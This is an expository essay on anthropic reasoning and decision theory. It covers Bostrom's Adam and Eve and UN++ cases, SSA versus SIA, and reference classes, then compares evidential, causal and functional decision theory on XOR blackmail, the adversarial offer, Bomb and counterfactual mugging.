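Adam can wait for a deer to appear instead of hunting. He can even repeat this, though getting a deer on each of ten mornings would require him to resolve to have something like 10⁴⁰ descendants unless the deer appeared.

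Eve's version seems to change the past. After Adam has shuffled a pack of cards, Eve decides that the top card shall have been the queen of spades, and they resolve to have a child unless it is. If having a child would lead to two billion people, her credence that the queen of spades is on top rises from 1/52 to near certainty, leaving a chance of about one in twenty million that it is another card.

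The last story is set in 2100 rather than in Eden. An all-powerful and perfectly stable world government, UN++, learns that human settlements are threatened by a series of possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that for each burst that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived by m. Under SSA, the probability that any given burst doesn't occur then rises from 1/10 to m/(m + 9). If m is 1,000 and there are ten possible bursts, UN++ should be about 91% confident that none will happen, compared with a probability of one in ten billion without the resolution.

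### Credence, chance and influence

These stories seem to refute SSA because it appears to imply that Adam has psychic powers. Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that if deer kept appearing at the right moment for long enough, this would amount to paranormal causation. But he denies that SSA predicts this, because it implies only that Adam should expect a deer, and Adam could be wrong.

Suppose an observer outside the reference class knows just what Adam knows about the world. She has no surprisingly early birth rank to explain, so her credence that a deer will come stays at one in ten thousand even when she learns of Adam's plan. We are in a similar position, and we can ask what would have happened if a real Adam had tried this. Bostrom uses Lewis's account of counterfactuals, under which we consider the possible world most like ours in its laws and in its history up to Adam's choice.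 In that world the deer are wherever they already were, and no law connects them with his intentions. So if Adam had tried it, almost certainly no deer would have come.

Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use it, because it relies on our knowledge that many people were born after him. If he knew that too, he would be certain that his plan would fail, since the plan allows for later people only if the deer stays away. By forming the intention, he learns only what he chose. His choice is evidence that a deer will come, but it doesn't cause the deer to come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it.

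UN++ seems harder to dismiss, because people might really set up such a government. If doing so would give us good reason to expect no bursts, we may seem to have the power to prevent them already. Bostrom replies that this confuses a conditional probability with a counterfactual. The probability of no bursts may be high given that UN++ adopts the plan. But if nobody adopts it and bursts occur, it doesn't follow that there would have been no bursts if someone had adopted it.

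Bostrom treats objective chance separately, in the case of Quantum Joe. Joe is alone in the universe and has a device that outputs a random digit. Unless the digit is zero, another machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Joe knows the chance of a zero is 10%, but under SSA his credence in a zero is about 99.9%. This appears to break Lewis's Principal Principle, under which people should match their credence to the known chance. However, the principle makes an exception for inadmissible information, which is information about the outcome that the chance doesn't reflect. Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his own place among all observers is information of this kind. Joe can therefore accept the 10% chance and still bet on zero.

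The accusation that SSA implies psychic powers fails, because the deer's chance of coming stays the same and Adam has no influence over it. Only his credence changes, but even that is hard to accept. Bostrom himself finds it deeply counterintuitive that Eve needn't worry about pregnancy, that Adam should expect the deer, and that Joe should second-guess quantum physics.

Bostrom offers a partial defence: any rule for reasoning under uncertainty will mislead people in unusual positions. The ten prisoners in red cells lose their bets, and nobody blames SSA for that. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a 2024 paper in *Synthese*, answers that Adam's confidence is unreasonable on his evidence, whether or not he turns out to be right. We would likewise reject a theory that told people who feel lucky to be 90% confident of heads, even if the coin landed heads. This seems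 right, because Bostrom's defence shows only that a good rule can lead to a false belief.

### Whether Adam could ever be in this position

Others have criticized the stories themselves. John Leslie told Bostrom that Eve should take the risk of pregnancy seriously, because SSA works smoothly only if the relevant parts of the future are already as good as settled. Bostrom replied that we can suppose they are, and ask whether that makes SSA's advice to Eve any more plausible.

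Bostrom also points out that anyone who accepts SSA should think we are extremely unlikely ever to be in the position of UN++. If we were, either a series of astonishing coincidences would follow or we would turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of people, and SSA makes both improbable. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković similarly argues that Adam should expect something to prevent him from carrying out his plan, just as a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather should expect something to stop him.

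*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies with a case whose conclusion is harder to avoid. A device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and humanity faces hardly any other threat. If there will almost certainly not be many more people, the most likely reason is that the number comes up 47, so people should expect that result. The paper adds that Ćirković's reply has its own odd consequence, since Adam would have to doubt that he will carry out an ordinary intention merely because doing so would give him many descendants. Bostrom's simpler answer to Ćirković is that more realistic numbers make the shifts in probability smaller, and so harder to notice, but don't remove them.

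### What Adam should do

If Adam accepts the credences SSA gives him, EDT and CDT disagree about his plan. Suppose the deer is worth 1 to him, losing Eden is worth −1,000, and he and Eve will have no children unless the plan requires it. EDT uses the probability of a deer given each choice. It recommends the plan because forming the intention is worth about 0.99999 − 0.01, or 0.99, while not forming it is worth 0.0001.

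For CDT, let d be Adam's present credence that a deer will come, which nothing he does now can affect. Not forming the intention is worth d. Forming it is worth d − 1,000(1 − d), because he gets the same deer if it comes and loses Eden if it doesn't. The plan is worse for every d below 1, just as one-boxing is $1,000 worse in Newcomb's problem whatever the opaque box contains. So a causal decision theorist can accept everything SSA implies about the deer and still go hunting.

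Eve's problem with the serpent is different, because embracing Adam can cause a pregnancy. Suppose her body already settles whether she would conceive if she embraced him. SSA makes her credence that embracing him would lead to a child about 0.5% if she is 99% sure she will do it, and about 49.5% if she is 99% sure she won't. CDT may therefore approve of whichever choice she already expects to make.

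Bostrom finds the same instability in the UN++ case. Non-causal theories recommend the resolution if the bursts are bad enough. CDT rejects it, unless combined with a theory of causation that counts a sufficiently striking series of coincidences as causal influence. On such a theory, UN++ has reason to think it has this influence only if it expects to adopt the resolution, so it should do whatever it guesses it will do.

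An appendix describes a Newcomb problem in which the opposite happens and every provisional decision undermines itself. The predictor may fill the opaque box before the agent chooses or wait to see what she takes, and a second, equally reliable predictor tells her that the first will wait if and only if she takes both boxes. If she expects to take both, she should think her choice will determine the opaque box's contents, which is a reason to take only that box. If she expects to take only the opaque box, she should think its contents are already fixed, which is a reason to take both.

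### Changing the reference class

Under CDT, Adam acts differently but still expects a deer. To change that expectation, Bostrom gives up the universal reference class in the book's next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*. He replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life, and allows different moments to have different reference classes.

He works this out in a smaller version of the coin case. If the coin lands heads, a machine creates one man with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, it creates only the man with the black beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where he can see his beard. Counting each hour as one moment, a man sees a black beard in one of the two moments on tails and one of the four on heads. If all these moments belong to one reference class, a man who sees a black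 beard should lower his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. But if the moments in which a man knows his beard is black form their own class, every moment in that class involves seeing a black beard, however the coin lands. Seeing one then tells him nothing about the coin, and his credence stays at 1/2. Similarly, if the class for Adam's present moment excludes his descendants, his being early is not surprising, and the chance of the deer appearing remains one in ten thousand.

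This looks like a refusal to learn from evidence. Bostrom answers that the man in the light has also lost some information, since he can no longer truly think "this is a moment at which I don't know the colour of my beard", so he doesn't have to simply update the opinions he held in the dark. Bostrom claims only that this makes the narrower reference class permissible, and says that anyone willing to accept the strange results may keep the universal one.

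But the class can't always be so narrow. Suppose one theory says that there are two black-bearded men and one white-bearded man, and an equally probable theory says the reverse. A man who sees that his beard is black should favour the first theory by two to one, but he can't favour either if his class contains only men who know they have black beards. The same restriction would prevent cosmologists from testing theories of a very large universe. Yet a class this narrow gave the answer Bostrom wanted in the coin case. He says that members of a class must be relevantly similar, but he has no other rule for when to use a narrow class and when to use a wider one. He suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, like the choice of prior probabilities. *Anthropic Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, identifies the choice of class as the key problem in applying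 SSA.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that no choice of reference class will help. Suppose that Adam doesn't yet know who he is, and gives equal credence to the first human having no descendants and to his having billions. If he learns that he is not the first human, he will be certain that there are many people. If he learns that he is the first and stays at 50%, then learning his birth rank could only have raised his credence in many people. But a rational person can't expect new evidence to move his credence in only one direction. Bostrom could repeat that Adam has lost the information that he doesn't know his birth rank. But everyone who learns something loses this kind of information, so Bostrom would have to explain why the loss matters here and not when a prisoner discovers the colour of his cell.

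Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, cites the vagueness of the reference class as a reason to reject the doomsday argument altogether. Including other great apes in the class could change the argument's probabilities tenfold. If descendants with computers in their brains don't count, the argument may give no reason to doubt that the galaxy will be colonised. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) proposes treating the class as the people the agent cares about, which would make it a matter of values.

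Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their example is Alice, who has lived her whole life in a cell and knows only that she was born in Wales. If her class is the people of Wales and the United States, her birth in Wales is evidence that Wales has a large share of their combined population. If the class is enlarged to the United Kingdom and North America, she learns instead about the Welsh share of that larger population, which is the United Kingdom's share multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom. These are different quantities, so her conclusions about the original ones stand. This doesn't help Adam, because he is asking how many people will come after him, and a class that leaves them out is too small to answer that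 question.

### The self-indication assumption

Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), Adam should no longer expect the deer to appear, even if the reference class stays the same. SIA holds that an agent's existence is evidence that there are many observers. If one hypothesis implies a billion times as many people as another, the agent would have a billion times as many opportunities to exist under it, so she should multiply its odds by a billion.

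For Eve, this exactly cancels the serpent's argument. Her existence raises the odds of two billion people rather than two by a factor of a billion, and her being among the first two lowers them by the same factor. Her probability of pregnancy therefore returns to one half, and Adam's probability returns to one in ten thousand. In the hundred-cell case, Bostrom calculates that under SIA someone would be 100/101 confident of heads on waking and 1/2 confident after learning that she was in cell 1.

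He rejects SIA because of another story, in which physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that their evidence supports equally. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Bostrom sees no relevant difference between this presumptuous philosopher and someone who uses SIA to resist the doomsday argument. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković's reply to the physicist Ken Olum's defence of SIA, argues that one can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument, because a developed theory of observation selection effects avoids both.

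Neal's own proposal does not use reference classes. A reasoner conditions on the fact that someone with exactly her memories exists, but not on the fact that she is that person. Someone with Adam's memories exists whether or not the deer comes, so Adam's plan does not affect his credence that it will come. However, Brewer and colleagues object that when Neal's method is applied to life on other planets, it favours a crowded universe, much as the presumptuous philosopher does.

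*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* accepts both the philosopher's reasoning and SIA's support for belief in infinitely many people. Suppose a poker game a century ago would have led to a vastly larger population only if the players were dealt a long run of royal flushes. SIA can then make someone confident that they were. The paper contends that this is much less strange than expecting royal flushes in a future game. We often infer unlikely past events from their traces, and our own existence could be such a trace, but a future event has left none. The paper also claims that SSA is just as presumptuous about the past. If archaeologists found evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us had lived, a follower of SSA would have to tell them that their data were wrong, because we would be unlikely to have come so late.

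The paper also recommends being less than certain of SIA, which makes the philosopher less foolish. Suppose she is 90% sure of SIA and would give the physicists' two theories equal credence if SIA were false. If the experiment then favours the smaller universe by a million to one, she should abandon SIA and be more than 99.99% confident that the physicists' result is right. But being less than certain of SSA helps Adam almost as much. If he is 90% sure of SSA and 10% sure of SIA, one morning without a deer should make him give up SSA, though by then his plan commits him to having the child.

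## XOR blackmail and the adversarial offer: tests of evidential and causal decision theory

Dr. Evil's surrender and Adam's confidence in the deer both depend on disputed rules for dividing belief among observers, so a decision theorist can reject those rules and keep her theory. She can't do this with XOR blackmail or the adversarial offer, because neither involves duplicates or billions of possible descendants, and the agent in each case knows exactly who and where she is. XOR blackmail is an argument against EDT, and the adversarial offer is an argument against CDT.

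### XOR blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but famously honest and accurate finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter he has drafted. According to the letter, he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

1. She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000.
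2. She has termites, and she will not pay.

"XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". The letter arrives, and the homeowner has to decide whether to pay. Her payoffs are as follows:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| She refuses | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

The case originated in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). Levinstein and Soares use it against EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Soares and Levinstein (2017) say they prefer the case to the smoking lesion problem partly because the agent doesn't have to be uncertain about her own desires.

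An agent who follows EDT takes the letter as given and considers what each act would be evidence for. If she pays, statement 2 is false, so statement 1 must be true and she has no termites. If she refuses, statement 2 must be true and she has termites. Her expected loss is therefore $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

Under CDT, her probability t of having termites doesn't depend on what she does now. Her expected loss is $1,000,000t if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays, so she refuses.

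An FDT agent also refuses, but her calculation starts before the letter arrives. Let q be the probability of termites at that point. If her procedure returns "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound, and her expected loss is $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q). If it returns "refuse", the letter comes only when she has termites, and her expected loss is $1,000,000q. Her procedure's output affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

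Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between CDT and FDT by asking an agent who refused to pay what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would have had the same letter and the same termites, and been $1,000 poorer, which would mean that a predictor who never errs had erred. The FDT agent answers that she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

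To see what is wrong with paying, suppose the predictor tries his scheme on a town of 1,000 homeowners, ten of whom have termites.

| Policy in the town | Who gets a letter | Total paid to the predictor | Total termite damage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | The 990 without termites | $990,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Everyone refuses | The 10 with termites | $0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |

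The same ten houses have termites under either policy, and paying adds $990 to each owner's average loss. Paying also doesn't give owners more information. LessWrong's *termite dilemma* points out that a refuser who receives a letter gets a valuable free warning about termites. A payer who knows about the scheme gets the same warning when no letter comes.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the agent is an AI that trades shares and faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the AI asks it for $100 million on the same terms. Before any message arrives, the expected loss from the scandal is only $600,000. A policy of paying raises the AI's total expected loss to $100.2 million, because the message will nearly always come.

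### Defending the payment

The tickle defence, which relies on an agent's knowledge of her own desires, doesn't help because the letter links whether she has termites to whether she pays, however well she knows her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she will pay even if she already knows that she is going to. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, because she then can't conditionalise on it. They cite James Joyce's objection that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need someone else to identify the best act and convince the agent that she will choose it.

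A defender of EDT can reply that the homeowner's beliefs are accurate. Among people who get the letter, those who pay have sound houses and lose $1,000, while those who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. But refusers do better across the whole town. The comparison among people who get the letter is misleading because the predictor writes to payers only when they have no termites and to refusers only when they do.

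Before any letter comes, an evidential decision theorist would agree. A commitment to refuse would then give her no evidence about termites, and it would save her $1,000 if the house is sound. She would even pay a fee to bind herself, but if she can't, she will pay the predictor later. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, list XOR blackmail among the cases in which EDT is inconsistent over time. They think a defender can easily excuse such inconsistency when something happens between the two decisions to change what the agent's act is evidence of. Here, the letter's arrival makes that change. This explains why she changes her mind, but she still gives $1,000 to someone who has no effect on the condition of her house.

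Paying would make sense if the predictor were a real threat. Suppose he writes to everyone once a year, whatever they do, and puts termites in the houses of people he expects to refuse. Payers lose $1,000 a year and refusers lose $1,000,000. EDT and FDT recommend paying, while CDT recommends refusing, because the termites are either there or not by the time the letter comes. This version has the structure of Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist pays both this predictor and the one in XOR blackmail because paying is evidence that her house has no termites, though only this predictor bases the infestation on her expected response.

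### Paying to see more red lights

Lewis used Newcomb's problem to accuse EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose a poor example, because FDT also recommends one-boxing, though not on the grounds that it would be good news. They instead use a case in which an agent pays to make bad news less informative.

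John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds. In each round he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is red in any later round regardless of the coin. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

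If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he knows that the two lights are either red and red or green and red. If both are red, the second light adds no evidence and the chance of torture is 90%. If they are green and red, they are equally strong evidence in opposite directions and the chance is 50%. Unless he is certain that this is the first round, paying leaves him less than 90% confident of torture, so under EDT he should pay.

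Counting the lights shows how this works. Imagine 200 prisoners in John's position, with the coin landing tails for 100 of them and heads for the other 100. On average, they see the following numbers of red lights:

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

The payments produce nine extra red lights in each group. This makes a red light slightly weaker evidence of torture, but the captors still torture 100 men. Paying costs John at most $2, so EDT recommends paying even if avoiding torture is worth only $100 to him. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the money, since neither his act nor his decision procedure affects the coin.

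Isaacs and Levinstein distinguish this from cases in which EDT recommends paying to avoid information. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1, and that the predictor has also forecast whether she will pay. An evidential decision theorist will take both boxes if she sees inside and one box if she doesn't, so she pays to keep her later self from making a choice that she now regards as a mistake. John faces no later decision. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning before each attack and pays the company that sends the warnings to add some false alarms. EDT wouldn't recommend buying false alarms for the future, because they wouldn't change the risk of a migraine. But once she gets a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them in the past. John likewise pays now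 because paying is evidence that he has already paid.

The calculation depends on how self-locating evidence works. Some philosophers hold that it should never change an agent's opinion about what the world is like. On this view, John learns only that at least one of the two lights is red, which has a probability of 0.59 whether he pays or not. His credence in torture is about 84% either way, so under EDT he should not pay. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that few people accept this view, and then change the case so that the view makes no difference. A second coin makes one of the lights bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. On all the major views of self-locating evidence, his credence in torture on seeing a dim red light is then 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does.

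They also give a version with twins for readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality. They concede that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required agents to choose only options they would still endorse after learning they had chosen them. They reject this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. John's case is harder to dismiss than XOR blackmail because it needs no predictor, only John's knowledge that he would do the same thing in the other round.

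### The adversarial offer

Causal decision theorists have a similar problem in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer. Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

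| Her prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so he pays $1 for an average return of 75 cents. EDT recommends buying neither box, as do FDT and other theories that recommend one-boxing.

A causal decision theorist reasons from his beliefs about what the seller has already done. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

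P($3 in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P($3 in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the two sums together come to 1 + p₀. At least one box therefore has at least a 1/2 probability of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. So he buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, his choice becomes part of his evidence, and he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

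The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can use any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) instead of $3. For example, a seller who is right 55% of the time can use $2.10. The buyer thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but the one he buys is worth only 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

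### Paying to avoid the offer

So far, the buyer loses money only on average, and he may come out ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss guaranteed by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

A causal decision theorist could reject both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday, he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he predicts the result as an outside observer would. He expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays 20 cents to avoid it. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss.

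The trouble comes from Tuesday's decision, since an agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT the next day. A Dutch book usually requires that the bookmaker know no more than the victim, but here the seller has made a prediction. To meet this requirement, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest having someone else make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer about what is in them.

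### Replies on behalf of CDT

Some causal decision theorists would say that the buyer has stopped deliberating too soon. If he notices that he is inclined to buy box 1, this is evidence that the seller predicted it and left that box empty, so he should revise his probabilities and think again. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have developed theories of this kind.

The standard illustration is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory. Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow and has already written down the city where he predicts the man will be. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death's predictions are perfect. The man values his life at $1,000, and he can stay in Damascus for nothing or flee to Aleppo for $1. If he is 90% sure he will stay, he is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing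 at $899. This makes him more confident that he will flee, which makes fleeing less attractive. He settles on a 50.05% probability that he will stay, at which point each option seems worth $499.50.

The same process would leave the buyer evenly divided between the two boxes. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's derivation holds for any probabilities he might have, so each box would still seem worth at least $1.50. Further deliberation may change which box he buys, but he will still buy one.

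CDT can also leave an agent unwilling to protect himself. In Arif Ahmed's version of the story, both cities are free and a merchant sells a coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so the man has an even chance of surviving if he flips it to choose his city, and no chance otherwise. But whatever probabilities he starts with, under CDT at least one city is worth $500 or more to him and the coin is worth $499, so he refuses to buy it. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about Ahmed's case, gives the simplest example, in which the man is completely undecided. He already thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so the coin doesn't seem to improve his chances.

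If the buyer in the adversarial offer had such a coin, he could use it to choose a box and gain at least 50 cents on average, because at least one box contains $3. But ordinary CDT never requires him to toss it, because by his estimate the toss is never worth more than the better-looking box. If the boxes look equally good, CDT also allows him to choose alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

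CDT would require the toss if it allowed only ratifiable options, meaning options that still look best once the agent is sure he will choose them. A buyer who is sure he will take box 1 thinks box 2 is more likely to contain $3. One who is sure he will buy nothing thinks both boxes are probably full. Only the coin toss is ratifiable. But the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin. Then the toss is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin would rather not buy.

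A buyer using ordinary CDT may also refuse to buy in this version, since he may suspect that both boxes are empty. To make him lose money again, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the seller watch him and remove the money if he tosses a coin. He then avoids tossing it, because tossing it would cause him to lose about $1, which returns him to the original situation. This arrangement is elaborate, and their more persuasive answer is that some agents, such as a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, can't avoid being predictable. It would be strange if such a program could not follow CDT at all.

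A more promising defence gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one, as Weatherson proposed for Al and his duplicate. Box 1 might be probably empty on one set and box 2 probably empty on another. If he judges each purchase by the set least favourable to it, he declines both boxes. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on every set. The drawback is that he turns down two bets even though he knows at least one would win.

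The adversarial offer doesn't refute every causal theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes CDT as a family of theories that share a rule. If the prediction is causally independent of the choice, and one act does better than the alternative whatever the prediction was, an agent should choose that act. Buying a particular box doesn't meet this condition, because the box may be empty, so a theory can keep the rule and still reject the offer. The case counts against orthodox CDT, which uses a single set of probabilities and maximises causal expected utility.

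A causal decision theorist can also accept the recommendation and deny that the loss is irrational. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another blog post, argues that agents control only their present choice, so what they should do now doesn't depend on what would happen if they chose differently at other times. On Monday, the buyer can't stop himself from buying a box on Tuesday except by paying 20 cents. If he would otherwise lose 25 cents on average, paying is the best he can do.

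Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that changing one's mind over time is not always irrational. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would take both boxes afterwards. This is easy to excuse because she can no longer affect the prediction. But in the adversarial offer, the prediction is already in place on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his mind only because he treats his choice differently when the time comes to make it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it odd that many people accept Dutch book arguments for maximising expected utility but ignore one against a particular version of it.

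Another proposal is that on Tuesday he should follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, since planning to buy nothing is better than paying to cancel the offer. But if he receives only the offer of the boxes, the proposal changes nothing, and he still buys one. The proposal also lets irrelevant earlier decisions affect later choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen before her first decision, she takes one box, but only because she had a decision about a peppermint to make before the scan.

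The single offer is also a problem for anyone who relies on the claim that agents control only the present, because it involves just one decision and declining is free.

### Voluntary loss and modest predictors

Oesterheld and Conitzer prefer such cases to Newcomb's problem because the agent loses money voluntarily. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem may leave with less than one-boxers do, but she still gains $1,000, and she would never pay more than that to play. The buyer in the adversarial offer could keep all his money but chooses a deal that loses money on average.

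They also have a practical reason. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might still follow CDT in everyday life, because she is unlikely to face Newcomb's problem and so can expect to lose almost nothing by getting it wrong. But people have a reason to make the adversarial offer to anyone who will accept it. They also have a reason to try XOR blackmail, because it earns the predictor $1,000 from every payer whose house is sound.

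XOR blackmail doesn't need a perfect predictor either. Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor's forecasts are right only 55% of the time, so that the letter now reports what he forecast and not what the homeowner will do. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.8% if she pays and 1.2% if she refuses. That difference is worth about $4,000 to her, so EDT still recommends paying the $1,000. However, a cruder predictor, which is more realistic, also makes the tickle defence easier to apply. If he bases his forecast only on beliefs and desires that she knows she has, her act may give her no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT's reason to pay disappears.

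The adversarial offer keeps more of its force than the cases of Dr. Evil and Adam when it is made realistic. The seller needs only to predict another person's choice somewhat better than chance, which people and programs already do in simple games, whereas a critic can doubt that anyone could ever be in Dr. Evil's or Adam's position. It is also easier to agree that the buyer has made a mistake than that Dr. Evil has, because the buyer himself values the box at less than its price as soon as he has bought it.

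But even in a more ordinary case, a causal decision theorist need not agree that the purchase was irrational. If she thinks that only the effects of an act matter, she can respond to losing 25 cents as she does to missing the million in Newcomb's problem, and so small a loss gives her little reason to reconsider. Critics of FDT have done the opposite and raised the stakes to the agent's life.

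## Bomb: burning to death to save $100

The best known of these cases is Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill devised as an objection to FDT and presented in his 2019 LessWrong post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs her $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. Only one in a trillion trillion of his predictions is wrong. In a note, he explains that he predicted she would take Right and therefore put a bomb in Left.

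The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She knows she will never meet another agent, and that nobody has predicted any other choice she will make. So she can't gain a useful reputation by taking Left.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, because she knows where the bomb is. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, because if her decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have done so too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

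### The price of a life

To see how far this verdict extends, let V be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

| Her procedure's output | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | There is no bomb and she pays nothing | She burns to death | V × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Right | She pays $100 | There is no bomb and she pays at most $100 | About $100 |

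FDT recommends Left if the agent values her life at less than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars, and Right if she values it more. So it recommends Right to someone who would not risk burning to death for any sum, however small the chance.

The objection would still apply if the predictor were far less accurate. If V is $10 million, FDT recommends Left whenever he errs less than once in 100,000 times. Suppose he errs once in a million times and a million people face his boxes. If they all take Left, on average one of them will burn to death, whereas if they all take Right, they will pay $100 million in total. Given these numbers, a sensible person might adopt a policy of taking Left in advance, but the policy still requires anyone who sees a bomb in Left to set it off.

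MacAskill holds that any plausible theory must rule this out. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. She has no uncertainty left, so she doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. MacAskill has two replies to the objection that nobody should be completely certain about an empirical matter. He holds that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. A little doubt about the note wouldn't justify taking Left anyway, at least for an agent who goes only by her present beliefs. If V is $10 million, she should pay the $100 unless she is at least 99.999% sure that Left is empty.

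FDT already violates this principle when it recommends leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. But in that case, the agent can see the million dollars that are there because of her policy. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb, so if she does find one, the policy she adopted to avoid it has already failed.

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, used earlier to explain updatelessness, is a milder case with the same structure. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in the 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. An agent loses a coin toss, and Omega asks her for $100. If she had won, Omega would have paid her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay after losing. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950, but now that she has lost, paying only costs her $100.

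Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent learns of the deal only after she has lost, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands the same way in practically all of them, and hardly any other version of her collects the $10,000. She should therefore refuse under Guaranteed Payoffs but pay under an updateless theory.

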